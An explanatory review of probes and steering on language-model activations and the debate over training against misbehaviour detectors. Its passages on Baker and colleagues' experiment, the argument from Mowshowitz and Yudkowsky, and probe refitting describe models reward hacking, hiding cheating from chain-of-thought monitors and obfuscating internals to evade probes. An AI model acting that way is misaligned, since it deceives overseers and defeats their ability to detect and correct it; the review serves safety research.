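# Detectors and steering inside deployed AI models: how they can drive misbehaviour out of sight

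## Detectors, steering and optimization pressure: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers. Developers who run the model can record these numbers to look for deception and other misbehaviour that the written output may not show, or overwrite them to change what the model does. Both techniques began in research, and at least recording has reached commercial products such as Google's Gemini.

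Researchers disagree about what happens once developers act on these tools. Some worry that if a company keeps correcting whatever its detectors flag, the misbehaviour that remains in its models will be the kind the detectors miss. Others question whether developers should alter a model's internal state while it serves the public. A detector here is anything that flags misbehaviour, whether it examines a model's outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), or the intermediate numbers it computes.

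### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens' positions to the current one, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

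Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They change with each text, unlike the weights, which are the stored numbers that determine how the model computes.

The layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Information written to it persists unless a later layer removes it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to monitor or alter the model. Recording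 it at layer 20 captures whatever the first 20 layers have left there, and altering it at that point changes the input of every layer that follows.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. So if the model represents a property like dishonesty in the stream at all, it is natural to look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates. There is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 17th number in the vector, to stand for dishonesty.

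### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) find w and b by running labelled texts through the model, recording the activations at one layer near the middle, and fitting the probe so that its scores separate the two labels as well as possible. A text has one activation vector per token, so the token scores must be combined into a single number, and their basic linear probe averages them. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

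Suppose a probe reads activations with just two dimensions, training on honest and false reports has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and the threshold is 0. A new report with the activation h = (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, so the probe flags it. Another report, with h = (1, 2), scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and passes. A report at (1.5, 1.5) scores 0.5, so the probe flags it at a threshold of 0 but would let it through at a threshold of 1. On a plot of the two dimensions, the threshold of 0 is the straight line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1, and the probe flags every report on one side of it. Activations in a real model have thousands of dimensions, but the score is calculated the same way.

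A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer of the model it reads. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise responses in which a model argued for a plausible but wrong answer. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly towards the end. Accuracy also varied with model size, from chance for models of 1.5 billion parameters to 70 to 80% for models above 7 billion. Boxo and colleagues then searched for further directions that carried the same information, projecting each one they found out of the activations before looking for the next. They found about 20 in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A single linear probe reads only one direction, so even a very accurate probe may be using a small part of what the activations contain about deception.

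A high score means that an activation resembles, along w, the training activations that had the label. Whether it also indicates deception depends on how good the labels were and how closely the new text resembles the training text.

### Thresholds, recall and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of real cases it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so both rates rise or stay level. Developers can't set the two rates independently without building a better detector.

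*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of how steep this trade-off can be. Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents everyday office and shopping tasks, put them under various kinds of pressure, and had another model compare each agent's final report with the record of what the agent had done. The resulting labels covered falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation. They then replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on that model's activations.

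| False positive rate allowed, per harmless turn | Falsified reports caught | Deceptive reports of all three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

The same falsification probe therefore misses either four fifths of the cases or none of them, depending on a setting that changes the false positive rate by four percentage points. This difference would not be visible from the probe's AUROC, a common summary statistic that gives the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 out of a possible 1.

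The percentages are rough because there were only 37 positive cases, and the probe read a different model from the one that wrote the reports. The false positive rate is also measured per turn, while recall is measured per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one in about 15% of harmless runs of that length, and a rate of 5% would do so in more than half. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, which would lower those figures, but the 5% setting is clearly less attractive than it first looks.

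False positives are a bigger problem when harmful conversations are rare. If a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, it flags 10,000 of the harmless ones and 50 of the harmful ones, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. This is why developers who screen ordinary traffic tend to insist on very low false positive rates and accept lower recall. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with the most weight on false positives from ordinary, harmless material.

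### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. In the standard form, the developer picks a layer and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream there:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which sets the direction of the push, and α is a number that sets its strength. A negative α reverses the direction.

The usual recipe for v starts from two contrasting sets of texts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one showing its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter attached, and recorded the activation at the letter. Then they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the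 differences over all the questions:

v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

The two versions of a question differ only in the final letter, so taking the difference cancels most of what they share, and the remainder should mainly reflect the behaviour. An earlier method, described in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), used a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues say that averaging over hundreds of varied pairs makes the vector less noisy.

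In the two-dimensional example, suppose that false reports have an average activation of (4, 1) and honest ones an average of (1, 2). The steering vector towards falsehood is the difference, v = (3, −1). Applying it with α = −1 to the flagged activation (3, 1) gives (0, 2), and the probe's score drops from 4 to −3. Steering always changes a linear probe's score by α(w·v), whatever the model goes on to write, so the drop does not show that the report has become honest. Someone has to read the model's new output to find that out.

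Steering can visibly change what a real model writes. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked what it thought. The model called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it. The effect varied across behaviours. On multiple-choice tests of the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Large values of α degraded the text.

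Steering vectors can also overlap. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model towards several values at once, addresses the problem that different values may produce similar vectors, so that steering towards one also steers towards another. Probes and steering vectors for the same concept tend to be similar too. In Gemma 2 9B, *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found a cosine similarity of 0.86 between the directions from a logistic-regression probe and those from the mean-difference method, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

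### Training and deployment

A model's weights change during training. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and later reward it for good performance on tasks. The model makes many attempts, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In deployment, when the model serves users, the weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next, although the activations differ.

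Steering belongs on the deployment side of this line, although developers can also use it in tests. It doesn't change the weights, and its direct effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector. It is also quick to set up. Panickssery and colleagues produced a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while retraining the same small model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Producing a vector requires only ordinary runs of the model, without the backward calculations that determine how each weight should change.

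"Training" can mean two things when discussing probes. Fitting a probe changes only the probe's parameters, w and b, and leaves the language model unchanged. Training the language model against the probe makes the probe's score part of the reward, so the model's own weights change in response to it.

### Optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours whatever scores well on a measure. A developer who only logs a detector's scores applies none. Using them to choose between two finished models applies a little, and rewarding a low detector score at every step of a long training run applies a lot.

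The standard warning about such pressure comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

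English hospitals were a clear example in the early 2000s. To shorten waits in emergency departments, the government set a four-hour target and published ratings that could get a hospital's chief executive fired. Some hospitals responded by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). This shortened the recorded wait but not the actual one, and the queuing ambulances could not answer other calls.

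Waits do seem to have fallen under the target, though by less than the official figures implied. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared those figures with an independent survey of patients. Officially, 96% of patients in 2004/05 spent less than four hours in the department. In the survey, 77% did, up from 69% two years earlier. New Zealand adopted a six-hour target in 2009, and Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) found in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* that manipulation of the figures increased after the genuine improvements had been made. They concluded that this was possible because nobody independently checked the recorded times. In both countries the measure kept some value under pressure, but researchers needed a second source of information, which hospitals had no reason to game, to judge how much.

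Suppose a measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error, and someone keeps only the candidates with the highest M. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with equal variance, a candidate that measures 4 has an average true value of 2. Selecting harder still improves G, but on average only half as much as it raises M. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of G, the highest scores come mostly from candidates with enormous errors, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes cases in which further selection on M makes the expected G fall. The damage therefore depends on how the errors are distributed at the extremes, where data are usually scarcest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a measure may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization and fail under strong optimization, so a successful trial at low pressure is only limited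 evidence that the measure will work at high pressure.

The problem in the ambulance example also arises in AI training. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent under pressure to maximise test coverage, which may write tests that run every line of a program but check nothing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the intended task. A detector's score also stands in for a goal. Here the measure M is the absence of flags, and the goal G is good conduct.

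### Two separate questions

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divides work on a model's internal representations into reading and control, and treats a better understanding of the representations as a foundation for controlling them. Reading and control techniques share much of their mathematics but raise different problems.

A probe that only reads a model's activations does not change them, so the model writes the same text with or without it. The probe can affect the model only through what people do with its score. They can use it to block or investigate a reply, include it in a training reward, or use it to decide which model to release. The effects of reading a model's internals therefore depend on those decisions, and on how much optimization pressure each one puts on behaviour that the probe cannot detect.

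Changing a model's internals affects it immediately, with no decision in between. This raises the questions of whether the change has only the intended effect, whether the model can detect that its activations have been altered (researchers have trained models to report this, but models without that training rarely do), and whether a company should make such changes to a model that the public is using.

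## The argument for never training on the detector

The most direct way to act on a detector is to lower a model's training reward whenever the detector flags it. Some writers on AI safety think developers should never do this with a detector that examines how a model reaches its answers. They expect such training to remove the flags but not all of the misbehaviour, and developers who relied on the detector would have no way to notice the misbehaviour that remains.

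### The rule and its source

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave training on the detector its usual name in a March 2025 post called *The Most Forbidden Technique*. An AI produces a final output, X, by some method, M, and people analyse M with a technique, T, to learn what the AI is doing. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X, never on M or T.

For a coding agent, X would be the finished program, M would be the chain of thought and the activations behind it, and T might be a probe or a second model that reads the chain of thought. The rule lets developers reward the agent when its program works, but not take reward away because the probe fired. Mowshowitz argues that developers rely on T to find out when a model is misbehaving. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they lose their view of the model "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going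 on".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made much the same argument three years earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. According to item 27, training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" pushes partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. So Yudkowsky accepts that the training does some good, but the detector gives the same reading for both results.

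Nearby items on the list explain why this matters so much to Yudkowsky. An AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, so watching its behaviour cannot settle questions it has a reason to mislead them about. That makes evidence from inside the model unusually valuable. But item 26 is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a detector purely for observation. Yudkowsky writes that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't. A detector that nobody trains on can raise an alarm, but developers still have to work out what went wrong and find another way to fix it.

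### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. Every detector available today misses some misbehaviour.
2. Training that penalises flags makes unflagged behaviour more common. Good conduct is unflagged, and so is any misbehaviour that the detector misses.
3. On some tasks, training can find misbehaviour that the detector misses and that earns at least as much reward as good conduct.
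4. A model can therefore finish this training with no flags and plenty of misbehaviour, so a silent detector is no longer good evidence that the model behaves well.
5. Developers need evidence of misbehaviour that outputs do not reveal, and they get most of it from detectors that examine a model's reasoning or activations.
6. Developers should therefore not train on those detectors.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The probe in the AgentDecept experiments missed about a quarter of the deceptive reports even at the most lenient threshold.

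The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and whether that premise holds depends on the task. Suppose a coding task gives one point when a program passes its tests, and honest work succeeds 60% of the time. A blatant cheat always passes the tests, but the detector always catches it and cancels the point. A subtler cheat that also always passes, but that the detector never catches, averages 1 point against 0.6 for honest work, so training favours the cheat. If the detector caught the subtle cheat half the time, the cheat would average only 0.5 and training would favour honest work. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail, and with detectors that have a consistent blind spot. Training can reinforce the subtle cheat only if the model sometimes produces it.

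The model in this example need not want to hide anything. One reader of Mowshowitz's post imagined aliens who conquer the Earth, scan everyone's brain for disloyalty and execute those who fail. A person in the scanner could not decide to think loyal thoughts, but after ten thousand years humans might have evolved brains that passed the scan while the disloyal thinking happened somewhere it did not reach.

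Some designs try to reduce the pressure by using the probe's score only as part of the reward, so that training never calculates how to change the activations to lower that score. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that this is not enough. If an action earns more reward and the probe misses it, training will reinforce that action, along with the internal computation that led to it. The post makes an exception for a probe so accurate that the model never happens to produce anything that gets past it.

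Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, calls the argument "100% right" as applied to language models in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He argues that training will push the model to undermine any detector whose rating feeds into the reward, whether that detector is a linear probe or a team of researchers who pause the model at every step, study its activations for a week and rate them for scheming from 0 to 10.

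Byrnes allows two exceptions. The first is a detector so thorough that it catches every bad thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely to work. The second comes from the human brain. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read the brain's beliefs. Byrnes argues that this works because the reward changes a person's desires, while a separate process corrects beliefs when predictions fail. The reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs that it reads. A language model has no such division, so a penalty can alter the same representations that the detector examines.

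Byrnes later added that even the brain-like design is not fully safe. Suppose a system has two deceptive plans available, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If it happens to carry out the second, the reward will make it do so more often. Preventing the reward from changing the system's beliefs makes it harder for training to create the second plan, but training can still reinforce that plan once it exists.

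### Evidence from written reasoning

The best-known experiment on this question comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests succeed without writing the function they were supposed to check. They penalised the model whenever a second model found signs of such reward hacking in its chain of thought. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the model learned to hack without making it obvious in its chain of thought.

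This is what the third premise predicts. The penalty changed the monitored part of the process, but the cheating continued. Anyone who judged the training by the monitor alone would have considered it a success.

However, the experiment's design made this outcome more likely. Baker and colleagues deliberately showed the monitor the model's reasoning but not its code edits or tool use, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. They acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argues that this design made obfuscation the easiest strategy. The model could keep cheating in its code as long as its reasoning looked innocent. A monitor that also saw the code would have caught more of the subtle cheats, and honest work might then have earned more reward than cheating. The experiment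 shows that a penalty on reasoning can produce hidden misbehaviour, but not how often that would happen with a monitor that had the full record.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from the study that the trouble comes from rewarding both a model's results and its reasoning. If developers reward only results, he expects a lot of reward hacking, but they can see it in the chain of thought, at least while models are not too capable. Rewarding only the process, by training a model to imitate a teacher's reasoning, is probably fairly safe, but he doubts that it can produce the most capable models. Rewarding both results and clean reasoning encourages the model to cheat without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

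Baker and colleagues tested written reasoning, so extending their result to activations is an inference. The selection argument applies to both, since it requires only a reward and a detector with gaps. But a model can word the same plan in many ways, whereas activations are the computation itself, so a penalty on activations might be harder to satisfy without changing the behaviour, though this is uncertain. Some direct evidence comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in such penalties working. In the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath concedes that simple forms of training against a probe can teach a model to fool the probe while leaving the behaviour in place, but reports that modified methods have held up so far.

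Goodfire uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to guide their training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion from February 2026, includes the objection that the modified methods only move the training pressure into parts of the model that developers don't know about or don't fully understand. On this view, a method that has passed every test so far may only have moved the problem to where the tests can't detect it. That is possible, but no experiment could rule it out completely, so it is a better reason to demand stronger tests than it is evidence that a particular method has failed.

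### A test set for alignment

Machine-learning researchers normally keep some of their data, called a test set, out of training and use it only to check the finished model. They need it because a model can fit its training data perfectly without having learned anything useful. For instance, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, even if someone chose their heights at random, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that the curve will predict an eleventh. If a researcher then adjusts the curve to fit the eleventh point, that point can no longer test the curve, and the researcher needs a twelfth.

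Developers can apply the same idea to a model's conduct by keeping a "held-out" detector out of training and using it as an independent check. Goodfire credits the plan to use interpretability as a test set to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Part of the attraction is that tests of behaviour find only the failures that someone thinks to test for. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. People now find them by trial and error, but a good enough view of the model's internals might let developers block them systematically.

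The idea became central to a public argument in early 2026. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research of the kind Goodfire was doing. He called forbidding training on internals an isolated demand for rigour, since all training optimises for some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. One critic replied that "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment".

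If penalising what a detector flags is so dangerous, it is not obvious why Mowshowitz's rule should permit training on outputs, since a human rater who marks down bad answers is also a detector with blind spots. The alignment researcher John Wentworth applies the argument to outputs too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that he objects even to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

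Bronson Schoen, another of Nanda's critics, answered the puzzle differently. Schoen argued that the essential thing is to have a held-out detector, and that outputs are a safer training target than internals because of the order of cause and effect. A model's activations produce its chain of thought, which helps to produce the output. Developers who train on outputs can check the chain of thought to see whether the improvement is real. If they have spoiled the chain of thought by training on that too, they can still check the activations. But if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to stop, they have nothing further back to examine. "The obvious possibility", Schoen wrote, is that the model now has "obfuscated internals".

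Schoen's version is narrower than Mowshowitz's rule. It requires developers to keep at least one trustworthy detector out of training, and leaves open whether they may train on others. A rule against ever training on a detector also depends on the claim that detectors tend to fail together, so that training on any of them makes the rest unreliable. Experiments that measure feedback spillover provide the evidence on this. Goodfire suggests using faster interpretability tools in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing, but acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. This limits how independent the tools can be of one another. For this reason, a reader of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* said that developers should not train on the held-out test or on "anything remotely similar to it". The same reader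 thought the chain of thought was the best candidate for the held-out test.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes instead that a company keep a copy of the model from before it trains on its interpretability tools. That training would come at the very end, with no further training to improve capabilities, because the model could otherwise relearn the bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. The company would run its safety evaluations on the earlier version, trust the new version no more than the earlier one, and make both equally available to the public. The detector's readings would then remain meaningful for the earlier version. However, the company would be deploying a model that differs from the one it evaluated, and the final training step might have introduced faults that the evaluation could not have found.

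Some people doubt that the comparison with a test set holds. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on at least some detectors. In the discussion below the post, its author notes that parents do not usually hold back lessons about good behaviour in some situations just to see whether their other lessons carry over. Teaching good conduct widely may matter more than keeping a clean measurement. But parents can also learn about a child from teachers, neighbours and years of ordinary contact, and they did not optimise the child's upbringing for what those people see. A developer about to release a model may have far fewer independent sources, which is why critics of training on detectors are so reluctant to give one up.

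The held-out detector's value also depends on how well it works. Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector for language models, and thinks it is unsettled whether interpretability is useful as a test set. If today's probes are poor tests, training on them gives up less, but the people harmed by a bad decision may be relying on better probes that do not exist yet.

### The burden of proof

Nanda argued for research partly because so little is known about whether training against a probe would ruin other interpretability tools or leave them intact, which can only be learned by experiment. Schoen agreed that these may be empirical questions but objected to how AI companies act before they are answered. Schoen argued that companies apply an "inverted burden of proof": unless someone has already shown that a method causes obfuscation, they assume that it may not and use it if it helps them build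 or sell a product.

Schoen's main example was the chain of thought. Anthropic had originally trained on it, and OpenAI had to produce a study to establish that such training leads to obfuscation. Schoen expects the same pattern with model internals. A company would find that including a probe in the reward seems to cure reward hacking, and would use the technique even though nobody had a held-out detector they trusted to still work after the training.

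The argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to caution because this harm looks like success. A developer will soon notice if a new training method makes a model slower or less accurate. But if the method breaks a detector, the detector stops flagging misbehaviour, which is also what would happen if the method had worked. Waiting for signs of trouble is therefore a poor policy unless someone has set up an independent way to look for them.

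*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* replies that, besides running experiments, people can think through a training setup in advance and judge which outcome it favours. For example, penalising a model every time its reasoning mentions deceiving its trainers seems more likely to teach concealment than training it to reason about a written rule against such deception would. The post accepts that intuitions about training are often wrong. Nanda worries that untested assumptions could make a promising line of research taboo.

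These positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Nanda calls it a high priority to find out how dangerous such training is, and Schoen objects chiefly to companies deploying a method without finding out. Before using a method on a product, a company could reasonably be required to show, with a detector it had kept out of training, that the method does not merely hide misbehaviour. Researchers could still run the experiments needed to meet that requirement, but companies could not use the method first and study it later.

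### What developers say they do

According to the April 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment and a public statement by Sam Bowman of Anthropic both say that the judge scoring a model's conduct during training does not see the model's chain of thought. But the post also notes that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against the chain of thought by accident.

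The argument also depends on what counts as training on the reasoning. Deliberative alignment, for example, teaches a model to think about written safety rules before it answers. In the first stage, a copy of the model is told to consult the relevant rules, and the model learns to imitate the copy's reasoning and answers without being given those instructions. In the second stage, a judge scores only the answers. Schoen counts this as optimization of the chain of thought and complains that OpenAI has not measured whether it causes obfuscation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers the first stage probably harmless, because imitation leaves the model little freedom to develop a hidden way of reasoning, but admits that this argument is vague.

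Some suggestive evidence supports Schoen. A commenter on the post who had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training reported that those versions' reasoning contained less of the strange, repetitive language that made the released model hard to read. The commenter had previously blamed that language entirely on training for capabilities. The comparison does not prove that deliberative alignment caused the language, and legible reasoning can still leave out what matters. But the commenter complained that visible damage to the reasoning had not stopped people from using the method.

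In another case, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained models against scheming. This reduced the rate of covert actions in their test environments from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. A reader of Mowshowitz's post noticed that the researchers had relied on legible chains of thought both to train the models and to demonstrate misalignment. The drop in covert actions is a change in behaviour, so it does not depend on the reasoning being honest. Using the models' reasoning after this training to judge their motives would be harder to justify.

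Nanda described the convention on activations more bluntly in February 2026, saying that developers consider it fine to train on behaviour and bad to train on the chain of thought, and that "no one can be bothered with the internals". Nanda expected the difficulty of changing a large company's training systems to discourage training on internals for some time. A critic replied that adding a probe would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that the simplest version, which includes the probe's score in the reward, would be only "fairly annoying" to build.

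## The argument for using internal signals in training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He treats a probe's score as another stand-in, and wants experiments on whether it is a worse one than a rater's approval or a passed test.

Nanda also argues that training on internals could help because some aims are hard to express in terms of outputs. A developer may want a model that does the right thing for the right reasons, not one that behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. During the test both models write the same text, so a reward based on the text cannot favour either, but a reward based on activations might. Critics want to save the information in activations for checking the finished model, while Nanda wants to know whether developers could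 use some of it in training and still rely on the rest for those checks.

Nanda doesn't think a demonstration of hidden misbehaviour would settle the argument. In his view, critics would also have to show that the method had failed to do what it was meant to do, or that it had broken a useful interpretability tool. The chain of thought was easy to show useful because anyone can read it. He says nobody has yet shown that internals have much practical importance beyond probes that catch misuse.

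### Changing the text or changing the activations

Nanda distinguishes training that sends gradients through a probe from training that only adds the probe's score to the reward. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases some quantity fastest. Backpropagation, or backprop, calculates it by working backwards through the layers.

Suppose a company trains a model to raise the score r that an honesty probe gives its answers. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, r depends on the text y and also on the weights that process the text. The gradient of the average score then has two terms:

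∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, E is an average over the texts it writes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations behind a text so that they score better, without changing the text. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a false report with the activation (3, 1) scored 4 on a deception probe. Training against that probe could shift the activation to (1, 2), which scores −1, while the report stayed false.

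Sending gradients through the probe uses both terms. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, called this an "extremely bad idea" in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, because a model can easily shift its activations away from the probe. Training leaves out the second term if the developer treats the score as a plain number in the reward. Nanda finds this approach less concerning, although he thinks it could still break the probe.

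One critic guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse, because gradients through a particular probe would probably teach the model to defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach it to keep its thinking from setting off probes in general. Neither side had data. Someone in the same discussion observed that a reward model, the network that companies train to predict human ratings, often ends in what is essentially a linear probe on its final layer, and that training against reward models has not obviously ruined interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network from the model being trained, so the precedent applies best to designs that also run the probe on a separate network.

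### Running the probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's design does keep them apart:

1. The developer copies the model before training and freezes the copy's weights.
2. The developer fits a probe to the copy's activations.
3. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer.
4. The copy reads the answer, and the probe scores the copy's activations.
5. The student receives the score as its reward, and training changes only the student's weights.

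The score now depends on the student's weights only through the text, so the second term of the gradient is zero. Changes in the student's own activations don't affect its reward unless they change the text. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the company's first experiment with the method, this is why the student learns to write text that scores well rather than to disguise its activations.

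The student can still fool the probe by changing its text. If some wording makes the copy's activations look honest when the claim is false, the student earns the reward for using it, and a long training run gives it many chances to find it. McGrath replies that this search is harder than one guided by a gradient through the probe. The reward is a single number for each attempt, whereas the gradient would specify how every weight should change.

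Nanda uses "frozen" differently, to mean a probe whose own parameters stay fixed during training. A developer could instead refit the probe every 100 steps or so to track changes in the model's activations. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective, and it worries him more. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions carrying much the same information about deception, so a model that evades one probe may still be readable along another direction. Repeated refitting would train against those directions one after another, and the model might end up with representations that no simple probe can read.

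A commenter disputed this, arguing that if a model has already shifted its representations once and a new probe can still read them, its next shift will probably be of the same kind, so refitting is no riskier than using the first probe was. Nanda replied that repeating the process puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable". Even if the commenter is right about each round, small risks accumulate in a way that supports Nanda. If each round independently carried a 2% chance of losing the ability to probe, the chance of losing it within 50 rounds would be about 64%.

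### The hallucination experiment

The main published test of a probe on a frozen copy is in a Goodfire paper, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). *Features as Rewards* aims to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked the claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers fitted probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

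One probe located factual claims in the text and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the student received a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, scored the result from the frozen copy's activations. The reward multiplied their score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so a garbled answer that happened to score well on a probe would receive little reward. Training ran for 360 steps.

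The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction came from components that run while the model answers. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it accounted for 35 percentage points, because it kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes. Fixing or retracting individual claims directly added 13, and the student's own reduced tendency to hallucinate contributed 10. Goodfire reports that even corrections from the untrained model, when inserted, reduced hallucinations by 24.9% through their effect on later claims. The 58% figure is therefore stronger evidence for monitoring and correcting a model than for training one on its internals.

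The training did not obviously damage the model. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, and the largest fall was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), so it wasn't avoiding errors by saying less. For a developer, the clearest attraction is the lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064.

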